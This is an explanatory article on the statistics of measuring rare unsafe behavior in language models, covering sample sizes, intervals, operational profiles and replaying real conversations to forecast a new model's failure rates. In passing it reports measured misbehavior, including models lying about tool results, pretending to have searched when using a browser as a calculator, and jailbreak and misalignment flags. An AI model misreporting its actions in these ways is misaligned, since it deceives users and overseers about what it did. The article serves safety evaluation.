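# Building safety evaluations for behavior that is rare in natural data

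## Why ordinary tests miss rare behavior

A safety evaluation measures how often an AI model does something its developers don't want it to do. For a large language model, the evaluator usually runs a fixed set of prompts through the model, has a person or a second model grade the responses, and reports the share of bad ones as the score. This works for behavior that appears in one response out of ten or fifty. But some harmful behaviors appear in at most one conversation in ten thousand, and a test of ordinary size will usually produce no examples of them.

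*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports how often 20 kinds of undesired behavior occurred in real ChatGPT traffic from GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. The most frequent, fabricating facts, occurred in about 322 of every 100,000 responses, and the least frequent in 2.2. Five of the 20 were rarer than 1 in 10,000, including extremist content, at 4.6 per 100,000. OpenAI's standard pre-release test for extremist content consists of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.0% unsafe on it. The three previous models also scored 0.0%, though their rates in real use were 0.1, 2.0 and 0.8 per 100,000, so the test missed a more than fivefold increase between the last of them and GPT-5.4.

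*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that evaluation sets hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. At a billion responses a day, even a behavior with a rate of 1 in 10,000 occurs 100,000 times.

From here on, "target behavior" means the model behavior whose frequency an evaluation is meant to measure. Its prevalence is the share of a stated population (of messages, conversations or users) in which it occurs. The deployment distribution is the mix of inputs a model receives in real use.

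### Rare inputs and rare outputs

A behavior can be rare because the inputs that trigger it seldom arrive, or because a given input seldom triggers it. Language models normally choose each word partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal a thousand times and a harmful answer once. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, treat these two causes as separate axes of evaluation and argue that existing work has mostly looked at the inputs.

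The link between the two is what Jones and colleagues call the elicitation probability, the probability that one fixed prompt produces the target behavior in a single sampled response. Write *D*(*x*) for the probability that input *x* arrives and *e*(*x*) for its elicitation probability. The overall rate is then a sum over all inputs:

*p* = Σ *D*(*x*) × *e*(*x*)

*D*, called the reference distribution, can be the deployment distribution or any other, but *p* is undefined until we state *D* explicitly. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) study the special case in which the model always picks its most probable output. Every *e*(*x*) is then either 0 or 1, so the behavior is rare only if the inputs that produce it are rare under *D*.

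Studies have found both failures that few inputs trigger and failures that a given input triggers only occasionally. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, generated about 100,000 variants of each of several school mathematics problems by changing the names and numbers. On one problem, about 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures came from variants containing the fraction 2/7. These were arithmetic mistakes rather than safety failures, but they show that failures can be concentrated in a narrow set of inputs. Angell and colleagues ran 313 plainly harmful requests on small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 random responses to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. A test that samples each prompt once would record nearly all of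 those requests as safe.

### A population with a known rate

In real data, nobody knows the true rate of a behavior, so it is hard to tell how far off a method's estimate is. In an invented population, the true rate is known. Suppose the population is 10 million conversations, 20,000 of which put the model in a risky situation, and the model shows the target behavior in 1,000 of those 20,000 and nowhere else. Risky situations make up 0.2% of the population and the model shows the behavior in 5% of them, so the prevalence is 0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

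The 5% failure rate could mean that the model fails every time on 1,000 of the risky conversations and never on the other 19,000, or that each of the 20,000 has an elicitation probability of 5%. A log with one response per conversation looks much the same in both cases. Running the 1,000 failed conversations again would distinguish them, because all would fail again in the first case and only about 50 would in the second.

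### Counting failures in a random sample

Naive sampling means drawing cases at random from the reference distribution and counting how many show the behavior. Suppose an evaluator grades 10,000 random conversations from the invented population. The expected number of failures is 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1. The chance of seeing no failures is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. The chance of seeing exactly one is also about 37%, two about 18%, and three or more about 8%. So tests of the same model might find no failures or a failure rate three times the true one.

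How large a sample would be enough? The number of failures in *n* independent draws follows a binomial distribution, and the estimated rate (failures divided by *n*) has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Dividing by *p* gives the relative error, the standard error as a fraction of the true value:

relative error = √((1 − *p*)/(*np*)) ≈ 1/√(*np*)

A sample of *n* conversations with failure rate *p* contains *np* failures on average. When failures are rare, the precision of the estimated rate depends almost entirely on how many the sample contains. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures, which means grading about a million conversations if the failure rate is 1 in 10,000.

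| Conversations graded | Expected failures | Chance of seeing none | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 316% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 37% | 100% |
| 100,000 | 10 | under 0.01% | 32% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | practically zero | 10% |

Reading the conversations in the last row at one a minute would take a person about eight working years, and the 95% interval would still run from roughly 0.8 to 1.2 per 10,000. Halving the error takes four times the sample, and measuring a rate one-tenth as high with the same relative precision takes ten times the sample. For a rate of 1 in 100,000 and the same 10% precision, Kim and colleagues calculate that 10 million runs are needed. OpenAI has more real traffic than almost anyone, but its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), which describes replaying past conversations through an unreleased model, still gives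 1 in 200,000 messages as the lowest rate its method could measure.

Comparing two models is even harder. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that an evaluator who wants an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the failure rate, from 1% to 0.5%, needs about 3,700 prompts per model. For a halving from 1 in 10,000, the same formula gives about 371,000 prompts per model. Naive sampling can't tell much lower failure rates apart. Wu and Hilton observe that once the true probability falls well below 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of samples, the sample average is almost always zero, whether that probability is 1 in 10 billion or ten orders of magnitude smaller.

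### What a clean result is worth

When *n* independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the true failure rate is about 3/*n*. This is called the rule of three. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p* for small *p*, *p* ≈ 3/*n*. At any higher rate, a run with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a given complication, for samples above 30.

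Suppose the evaluator of the invented population draws a clean sample, which happens 37% of the time. The upper bound is then 3 in 10,000, which is correct but weak because it allows for 3,000 failures in the whole population, three times the actual number. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean conversations. Kaur reviewed eight published test suites with between 250 and 2,100 prompts. For a behavior that occurs at a rate of 1 in 10,000, the smallest suite would miss it 97.5% of the time and the largest 81%. A clean run on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, supports an upper bound of 1 in 174.

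People also misuse the bound as an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, describes regulatory guidance that applies 3/*n* to side effects reported only after a drug goes on sale, and notes that this can make some of them look more frequent than they are.

One of the rule's two assumptions is that the trials are independent. But test sets often contain families of near-paraphrases, and a model that handles one member of a family probably handles the rest. With families of ten and a modest correlation of 0.1 within each, Kaur's correction divides the sample size by 1.9, so 520 prompts provide roughly as much information as 274 independent ones.

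The other assumption matters more. The bound holds only for the distribution that supplied the trials. An evaluator who happened to draw only from the 9,980,000 conversations without a risky situation could grade all of them, find nothing, and compute a bound of less than one in three million for a model that fails 1,000 times. Kaur puts the point formally: without some assumption connecting the test distribution to the deployment distribution, a clean test places no upper limit at all on the deployment rate. The gap between the two is measurable. By one text-similarity measure, the prompts in AdvBench and a similar suite were about three times as similar to one another as to 9,089 real user queries. (Those queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison leaves open how closely the suites resemble real attacks.)

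### Error bars on small counts

When a few failures turn up, the evaluator needs an interval around the estimated rate. The textbook choice is the normal approximation, or Wald interval, which is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from the observed rate. With no failures, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at zero, as if the model could never fail. With one failure in 10,000, the interval extends below zero.

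Two replacements are common. The Wilson interval keeps every candidate rate whose expected count is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed count, with the standard error computed at the candidate rate instead of the observed one. The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities and discards a candidate rate only if, at that rate, a count at least as extreme as the observed one, in the same direction, would have less than a 2.5% chance. The table below gives each interval for 10,000 graded conversations, in failures per 10,000. The last row shows how often each interval contains the true rate when that rate is 1 per 10,000.

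| Failures seen | Wald | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 3.84 | 0 to 3.69 |
| 1 | −0.96 to 2.96 | 0.18 to 5.66 | 0.03 to 5.57 |
| 3 | −0.39 to 6.39 | 1.02 to 8.82 | 0.62 to 8.76 |
| Contains the true rate | 63% | 92% | 98% |

(The upper limit of 3.69 exceeds the rule of three's 3 because these intervals are two-sided and leave only 2.5% in each tail.)

Statisticians have warned about the Wald interval for decades. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) called its coverage chaotic and recommended the Wilson interval or the Bayesian Jeffreys interval for small samples. The warning has reached AI evaluation only recently. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations of tens of thousands of small evaluations, in which nominal 95% intervals based on the normal approximation contained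 the true value 92.5% of the time at 100 questions and less often with fewer questions. It recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals and describes Clopper-Pearson intervals as too wide. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also chooses the Wilson interval for yes-or-no results.

That advice probably needs adjusting for rare behavior. The main simulation by Bowyer and colleagues drew the true success rate evenly between 0 and 1, which puts almost no weight on rates like 1 in 10,000. At such rates, the coverage of a 95% Wilson interval can fall well below 95%. If the expected number of failures is 0.17, a single observed failure produces an interval that starts at 0.18 and misses the true value, and coverage drops to about 84%. Clopper-Pearson intervals have at least 95% coverage by construction. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications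 to Large Language Models* (2026) describes their extra width as modest. Clopper-Pearson seems the better default for a count of zero or one, where false reassurance is the main danger.

### Finding more cases

Choosing a different confidence interval doesn't add failures to a sample that has none. The only way to find more failures without grading millions of conversations is to stop sampling at random, which introduces a different kind of error, bias. An estimator's variance measures how much its results scatter across repeated runs, and its bias is the difference between the average of those results and the true value. The expected squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias. Naive random sampling has no bias, so all of its error comes from variance.

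If the evaluator instead draws 500 conversations from the 20,000 risky ones, about 25 will be failures, giving a relative error near 20%. Naive sampling would need some 250,000 conversations to match that precision. But the resulting score is 5%, which is 500 times the prevalence, and a larger sample would only estimate the wrong number more precisely. Real test sets show a similar gap. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe responses to 5.7% of OpenAI's difficult prompts on hate, against 39 per 100,000 in real use, a factor of nearly 150. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off in general terms: direct sampling preserves the probability of failures but can't resolve very rare ones, while automated search finds severe failures without preserving their probability.

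Evaluators have four main ways of finding cases. They can filter a large pool of real conversations with a screening classifier, a low-compute model that scores every case so that graders examine only the suspicious ones. This misses whatever the classifier overlooks. They can sample risky cases more often than they occur and give each one a smaller weight to compensate, which removes the bias but lets a few heavily weighted cases dominate the result. They can write synthetic test inputs, or have a model write them, and get as many as they like, but without knowing how often similar inputs occur in real use. Or they can search adversarially, adjusting inputs until the model fails. This can prove that a failure is possible, but by itself it gives almost no information about how often the failure occurs.

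## Deciding which rate to measure

Before choosing among these methods, the evaluator has to decide what the rate should describe. A rate of "1 in 10,000" means little without a defined population (whose use of which model), unit (a message, a conversation or a user), event (what counts as an occurrence) and period. Defining all four before collecting any data is safest. An evaluator who stores messages without user identifiers, for example, cannot later compute a rate per user.

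### Units, events and periods

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for three kinds of rare conversation, each in two units:

| Signs of | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Emotional reliance on the model | 0.15% | 0.03% |

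Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* (2025) attributes a figure of 800 million weekly users to OpenAI's chief executive. At that scale, 0.15% is 1.2 million people a week. A reader who saw only the 0.05% figure might think the problem was a third as large.

In the suicide row, the user and message figures use different definitions. The user figure covers conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The message figure also includes implicit indicators and suicidal ideation. If OpenAI had applied the narrower definition to messages, their share would presumably have been lower and the gap wider. The other two rows use roughly the same definition for users and messages, and the share of users is about five to seven times the share of messages.

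All six figures describe what users wrote, so they measure how often a risky situation arises. The target behavior is a bad response to that situation, and OpenAI gave no absolute rate for bad responses. It gave only relative changes, such as an estimated 65% drop in responses that fell short of its standards on self-harm and suicide.

The same failures can produce very different rates depending on whether they are counted per response, per conversation or per user. Suppose the 10 million conversations in the invented population came from 1 million users in one week, with ten conversations per user and ten responses per conversation. If each of the 1,000 failed conversations contains one bad response, the rate is 1 in 100,000 responses and 1 in 10,000 conversations. The rate per user is 1 in 1,000 if the failures affected 1,000 different people, but 1 in 10,000 if 100 people had ten each.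 A rate per user is suitable when one bad answer can harm a person, and a rate per conversation when the harm builds up over many turns.

The period matters most for rates per user. A weekly share can't be converted to a yearly one without knowing how much the affected groups overlap from week to week. If a different random 1 in 1,000 users encountered a failure each week, about 5% would encounter at least one in a year. If the same 1 in 1,000 encountered one every week, the yearly figure would still be 0.1%. The number of users also changes. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put weekly users at more than 900 million by February 2026, so an unchanged 0.15% would mean at least 150,000 more people.

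Defining the event usually takes the most work. Anthropic's guidance *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* asks evaluators to state precisely what counts as a pass or a fail, to grade cases by severity, and to count needless refusals as well as harmful answers. It also asks them to test the product their claims are about, since a chatbot and the bare model behind it can behave differently. Borderline cases need written rules because even experts disagree about them. The clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

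### What a deliberately hard test set measures

OpenAI also tested the updated GPT-5 on more than 1,000 challenging conversations about self-harm and suicide. An automated grader found 91% of its responses compliant with the desired behavior, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI had selected the conversations because they were likely to elicit bad responses, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The 9% failure rate applies only to a reference distribution consisting of those conversations. An evaluator could build a set with almost any failure rate from the invented population by choosing how many known failures to include.

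Such a set is good for comparing versions of a model. It contains enough failures for a difference to show up in 1,000 cases, whereas a random sample might need hundreds of thousands, and it leaves room for improvement after models score 100% on easier tests. It can also reveal where a model has become worse. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the updated model scored higher than its predecessor in 12 of 13 categories of hard cases but lower on extremism, at 92.5% against 93.3%.

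The size of an improvement on a hard set is less trustworthy than its direction. OpenAI's figures allow a comparison with its estimates for real traffic:

| Topic | Failures on the hard set, before and after | Reduction on the hard set | Estimated reduction in traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% → 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 73% → 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% → 3% | 94% | about 80% |

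The two reductions are nearly equal for self-harm, although the traffic figure also reflects other safeguards that OpenAI added. For the other two topics, the hard set shows a larger improvement than traffic does. One likely reason is that OpenAI built these sets around cases its existing models handled badly, which puts the older model at a disadvantage. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a similar effect in its tests of jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. Older models score lower on these tests, as expected, because the prompts were designed to defeat them.

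### Four questions and the decisions they support

Much confusion about safety scores comes from using the answer to one question to settle another. Four questions are easy to mix up:

| Question | Answer in the invented population | Decisions it supports |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the behavior occur in use? | 1 in 10,000 conversations | How many incidents to prepare for, and which harm to reduce first |
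| How often does the model fail once a risky situation arises? | 5% | Which version to release, and whether retraining helped |
| Does a failure exist at all? | Yes | Whether to repair a particular fault, and whether anyone can claim the model never fails |
| Can a determined adversary cause a failure? | Unknown | Whether to restrict access or add safeguards around the model |

The prevalence of failures and the model's failure rate in risky conversations can change separately. If risky conversations doubled from 0.2% to 0.4% of traffic, the prevalence of failures across all traffic would double even if the model still failed in 5% of risky conversations. A developer that looked only at prevalence might blame the model for a change in its users.

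A list of known failures is a poor guide to how often failures occur. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, separates testing that looks for faults from testing that decides whether a system is acceptable. Zhao compares the first to driving practice, where an instructor repeats difficult maneuvers, and the second to a driving test, where an examiner tries to approximate ordinary driving. Zhao cites a 1984 study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Repairing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while repairing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

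The logs of the invented population can't answer the question about adversaries, because an attacker adapts inputs to the model's defenses rather than drawing them from ordinary traffic. The answer also depends on how hard the attacker tries. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra against attackers that adapt over several turns, the model succeeds at a budget of *n* attempts only if it resists all *n*. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of working, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed at least once 63% of the time. An attack success rate (the share of attempts, prompts or goals for which an attack worked) therefore means little without the budget.

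The same system card also includes a measure closer to how often misaligned behavior occurs in use. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, and GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as its predecessor. Readers can infer little from this result about how the model would fare against an attacker, or from the jailbreak results about ordinary coding.

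### Operational profiles and failure on demand

Software engineers worked through these distinctions long before language models existed. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, uses the term "operational profile" for a quantitative description of how a system will be used. Littlewood and Strigini (1997), in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, written for the European Space Agency, treat it as assigning a probability to every possible input. For a language model, the operational profile is the deployment distribution.

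They also explain when to stop measuring reliability by the clock. A safety system that acts only when something else has gone wrong may sit idle for years, so hours without failure reveal little about it. The useful unit is the demand, an occasion on which the system has to act, and the useful measure is the probability of failure on demand. If *P*(*x*) is the probability of demand *x*, and *F*(*x*) is 1 when the system fails on it and 0 otherwise, then:

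probability of failure on demand = Σ *P*(*x*) × *F*(*x*)

This is the earlier sum for the overall rate *p*, with a fixed outcome *F*(*x*) in place of the elicitation probability *e*(*x*). If the model's responses vary, *e*(*x*) replaces *F*(*x*).

The result depends on what counts as a demand. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, a demand on the protection software is an incident that should shut down the reactor. Engineers ran 5,000 simulated demands to support a claim of at most 1 failure in 1,000 demands (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016, *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*). In the invented population, the probability of failure on demand is 5% if only risky conversations count as demands and 1 in 10,000 if every conversation counts. Both figures are correct, but if a report gives one without defining a demand, readers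 may mistake it for the other.

### One model, different users

Reliability depends on the operational profile as well as the software, because the profile is part of the formula. Littlewood and Strigini observed that the profiles of operating systems differ dramatically between users, who therefore experience very different reliability. Zhao makes the same argument for language models and adds that users differ in what they require, so a response that is acceptable to one user can be a failure for another. Zhao's paper proposes a research program and has not tested its framework as a whole, but the central point follows from the formula.

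Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, show how much the mix of questions can matter. On two reading-comprehension test sets, GPT-4o answered about 91% and 55% of questions correctly, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 90% and 84%. If the harder set supplies 10% of the questions, the two models score about 87% and 89%. If it supplies 90%, they score about 59% and 85%. These mixes are hypothetical, and the ranking of the models barely depends on the mix, since GPT-4o leads only when more than about 97% of the questions come from the easier set.

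The models' ranking can also reverse when the mix of risky conversations changes. Suppose the 20,000 risky conversations in the invented population consist of 18,000 about drug doses and 2,000 with people in a mental health crisis. Model A, the one described so far, fails in 3% of the dose conversations and 23% of the crisis conversations. Model B fails in 8% of the dose conversations and 5% of the crisis conversations. A counseling service is considering both models for its own 10 million conversations, which include equal numbers of the two risky kinds.

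| Risky conversations | Failures of model A | Failures of model B |
|---|---|---|
| 18,000 dose, 2,000 crisis | 540 + 460 = 1,000 | 1,440 + 100 = 1,540 |
| 10,000 dose, 10,000 crisis | 300 + 2,300 = 2,600 | 800 + 500 = 1,300 |

Neither model has changed, but A goes from about a third fewer failures than B to twice as many. A fails less often than B only when dose conversations make up more than about 78% of risky conversations.

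The gap between two models' failure rates can depend on the test. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on single messages with clear risk of suicide or self-harm, Opus failed 1.4% of the time and Sonnet 1.3%. In longer conversations, the rates were 14% and 22%, respectively. When the models had to continue real conversations begun by older Claude models, which had sometimes handled them poorly, the rates were 9% and 27%. Anthropic notes that this last test measures how well a model recovers from a bad start, not how likely it is to respond well from the beginning.

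The remedy is to report a failure rate for each kind of situation, along with the assumed mix of situations, so that someone with different users can recompute the total. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) does this for systems built from several language models. It estimates failure on demand separately for each category of input, then weights the results by how often each category occurs. It estimates these frequencies from usage logs and allows for uncertainty about them when the log is short.

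Reweighting works badly for a category that the evaluator hardly tested, which is often the category that matters for rare harmful behavior. Bishop and Povyakalo give an example with 3,000 tests and no failures, in which only six tests covered the rarest category. If use matches the tested mix, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 1,000 demands. If the rarest category grows from 0.2% to 10.2% of use, the bound rises to 40 in 1,000, because six clean tests can't rule out a failure rate of 39% in that category. With another 300 clean tests in that category, the bound would stay at or below about 2.2 in 1,000 whichever category grew by ten percentage points. Keeping it near 1 in 1,000 would take 300 more clean tests in every category.

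*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) makes a more basic objection. AI agents, which use software tools and act over many steps, can meet web pages and instructions that nobody listed in advance, so there is no fixed distribution of demands to average over. This seems to be a good argument against a single permanent reliability figure. But the failure rate over last month's logs is still well defined, even if it may not hold next month. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) accordingly requires a reliability claim to specify the operating conditions it covers, define failure, and include documented evidence.

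Zhao gives an example of such a claim for a customer-support model. The population is the customers of one billing service, the unit is one billing-dispute conversation, and the event is a failure at or above a stated severity, such as materially wrong advice. The claim covers one version of the service for a limited period, and the operator accepts that version only if the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is below 2.5%. In Zhao's hypothetical result, the estimate is 1.8% but the upper bound is 2.9%, so the operator does not accept the version.

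## Sampling and replaying real conversations

The most direct way to measure how often a released model misbehaves is to sample its real traffic at random and grade each conversation. Apart from the grader's mistakes, the share graded as misbehavior is an unbiased estimate of the true rate.

Evaluators can sample uniformly from responses or from conversations. Sampling responses gives a failure rate per response, and a conversation with 40 responses has 40 times the weight of a conversation with one. If they sample conversations, each counts once, but the grader has to read a whole conversation to rule out a failure. Responses from the same conversation, like near-paraphrases in a test set, also tend to carry less information than the same number of independent responses.

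A model that nobody has used yet has no traffic to sample. Replay is the nearest substitute. The evaluator takes logged conversations with an older model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next response. The part that remains, called the prefix, is the input *x* in the earlier sum for the overall rate. Its frequency *D* comes from the old model's traffic and its elicitation probability *e* from the new model:

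forecast = Σ *D*(*x*, old traffic) × *e*(*x*, new model)

Apart from sampling error, the forecast is correct if the new model's users produce the same mix of prefixes and the model behaves in the replay as it would in production.

### The five steps of deployment simulation

Williams and colleagues built replay into a procedure with five steps, which they call deployment simulation:

1. Draw user turns uniformly at random from the current model's recent traffic. Keep each conversation up to and including that turn, and discard the rest.
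2. Have the candidate model write the next response in an environment that resembles production, including its tools.
3. Run an automated audit of the new responses to look for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any important new kinds to the list, freeze a grader prompt for each category, and use the share of responses that the grader flags as the forecast.
5. After release, run the same frozen graders on the new model's real traffic and compare the results with the forecasts.

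The fifth step is the most valuable because it can show that a forecast was wrong. A score on a hard test set is not a forecast of behavior in real use, so nothing that happens after release can show that the score was wrong.

The method simulates only one response. The candidate model continues a conversation whose earlier replies came from another model, and the method doesn't show how the user would have reacted to the new reply. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

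The audit for new kinds of misbehavior also has a detection limit. For GPT-5.4, the team assumed that at most ten new kinds existed and that the audit would find any that appeared at least ten times in the sample. A behavior that occurs 2.86 times per 100,000 responses appears 20 times on average in 700,000 responses, and has a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. With ten such behaviors, the chance of missing at least one is at most 5%. The audit found no new kinds in GPT-5.4's real traffic, which under these assumptions rules out any above that rate with 95% confidence.

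The weak point is the assumption that the audit never misses a behavior that appears ten times. The evidence for it is one behavior, calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator but acts as though it had run a search. This behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the team later showed that an audit of simulated traffic would have found it before release.

### Replaying the invented population

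Suppose each conversation in the invented population consists of one message and one response, and an evaluator replays a random 100,000 of them. A model that fails in 5% of risky conversations will produce about 10 failures, which gives a relative error near 32%, the same as in a random sample of 100,000 logged conversations. Replay makes random sampling possible for an unreleased model, but it doesn't reduce the number of conversations needed to find rare failures.

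A candidate that fails half as often would produce about 5 failures. If failures are independent, it would still produce at least as many as the old model in about one in eight comparisons.

The same number of replays finds fewer failures when conversations are longer. If each conversation has ten responses and each risky conversation has only one risky turn, the expected number of failures from the 100,000 replays falls from ten to one. Replaying every turn of the same conversations would bring it back to ten but would require generating a million responses.

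### How accurate the forecasts were

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of three earlier models. The 20 categories for GPT-5.4 were 11 kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and nine other behaviors, such as lying about a tool's results.

The team filed its first GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team inspected the outcomes. The main results use the April forecasts, so they are not strictly pre-release predictions.

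Williams and colleagues compared replay with two simpler methods. The first used OpenAI's deliberately hard prompts, which exist for nine of the content categories. They converted scores on these prompts into rates by fitting a line, on logarithmic scales, to three earlier models' scores and rates in production. For the second, they assumed that each behavior would stay as common as it had been with the previous model.

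| Test | Replay | Hard prompts | Previous rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction right, changes of at least 1.5-fold | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 | |
| Direction right, all changes | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 | |
| Closer to GPT-5.4's rate, nine content categories | 6 | 3 | |
| Closer to GPT-5.4's rate, all 20 categories | 11 | | 9 |
| Same, 11 categories that changed at least 1.5-fold | 8 | | 3 |
| Same, nine categories that changed less | 3 | | 6 |

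The first row, which pools three releases, gives the study's main result. Replay predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the hard prompts. Three of the hard prompts' six misses were on extremism, where their score stayed at 0.0% and so predicted no change. Without extremism, replay was correct in 9 of 10 cases and the hard prompts in 7 of 10. Replay still looks better, but its lead is about half as large.

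Across 60 pairs of a category and a release, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Using the previous model's rates as the forecast can also give a high correlation, because the most common behavior was almost 150 times as frequent as the rarest and common behaviors tend to stay common from one model to the next. For the 20 published GPT-5.4 rates, the correlation works out at about 0.88 for the replay forecasts and 0.87 for the previous model's rates.

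The formal test also found no overall gain over assuming the previous rate (p = 0.66). It used a penalty based on how improbable a forecast makes the observed count. If a behavior occurs *K* times in *N* responses, a forecast *p* receives:

penalty = −[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*

The penalty is smallest when *p* equals the observed rate, *K*/*N*. For the same proportional error, it rises much more in a common category than in a rare one. Replay forecast 127 cases of fabricated facts per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 322. Without this category, the total would have favored replay. But much of replay's advantage in the other categories came from lying about tools, where it forecast 198 per 100,000 and the actual rate was 207, up from 65 for the previous model. Because a few common behaviors decided the result, it is little evidence of how well replay forecasts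 the rarest ones.

The best argument for replay is in the last two rows of the table. A forecast of no change is accurate when rates change little, but it can never predict an increase. Replay did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially, but an evaluator can identify those categories only after release.

Individual forecasts can also be badly wrong. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5-fold, but replay predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 GPT-5.4 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Using the previous model's rate of 11.0 as the forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

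After seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues found a mistake in each comparison method, and both mistakes had favored replay. Correcting them raised the p-value for the comparison with hard prompts from 0.006 to 0.047, and the team says readers should not treat this result as confirmatory. The original March forecasts did not significantly beat either method (p = 0.13 against the hard prompts and 0.64 against the previous rate). The study gives fairly good evidence that replay can detect large changes, but weak evidence that its exact rates are better than those from last month's logs.

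### Changed inputs or an unfaithful environment

A forecast can fail because users bring different conversations to the new model, or because the model behaves differently in the replay than in production. To separate these causes, the team ran GPT-5.4 again after its release, this time on prefixes from its own traffic. Those inputs have the right distribution, so any remaining gap, apart from sampling noise, comes from the environment. The total error is then a product of two factors:

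forecast ÷ actual rate = (replay on old prefixes ÷ replay on new prefixes) × (replay on new prefixes ÷ actual rate)

The first factor measures the effect of changed inputs, and the second measures the effect of an unfaithful environment. These effects can partly cancel. For example, if the environment halves the rate and the old inputs raise it by 50%, the forecast is only 25% too low.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold, so the environment must have contributed at least an eightfold error to the calculator-hacking miss. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that their software for generating responses differed from the production version, which they have since fixed. This is encouraging because engineers can repair a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will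 ask next.

Changes in inputs still matter, since the rate of a behavior often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. OpenAI also changed its system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives) during those weeks, so the variation doesn't come only from users. The team had drawn prefixes from a long period and concluded that the most recent traffic might have worked better.

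OpenAI now reports these forecasts by comparing a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, rather than with the old model's production rate (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). The environment's distortion cancels if it distorts both models' rates by the same factor, but not if the environment suppresses a habit that only one of the models has. To check the environment, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on its own traffic and found a median error of 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behavior. Several of the misalignment errors were too large to be noise.

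The card reports increases and decreases that pass a significance threshold of 0.1, without correcting for testing many categories. At that threshold, testing 20 unchanged categories could produce up to two false positives on average.

OpenAI did not carry out the fifth step for GPT-5.5. OpenAI says the simulation had changed too much since that model's forecasts to compare them fairly with production rates. This weakens the main argument for the method. A developer can avoid the problem by keeping the old pipeline until the check is complete, or by storing the old responses and regrading them with the new graders.

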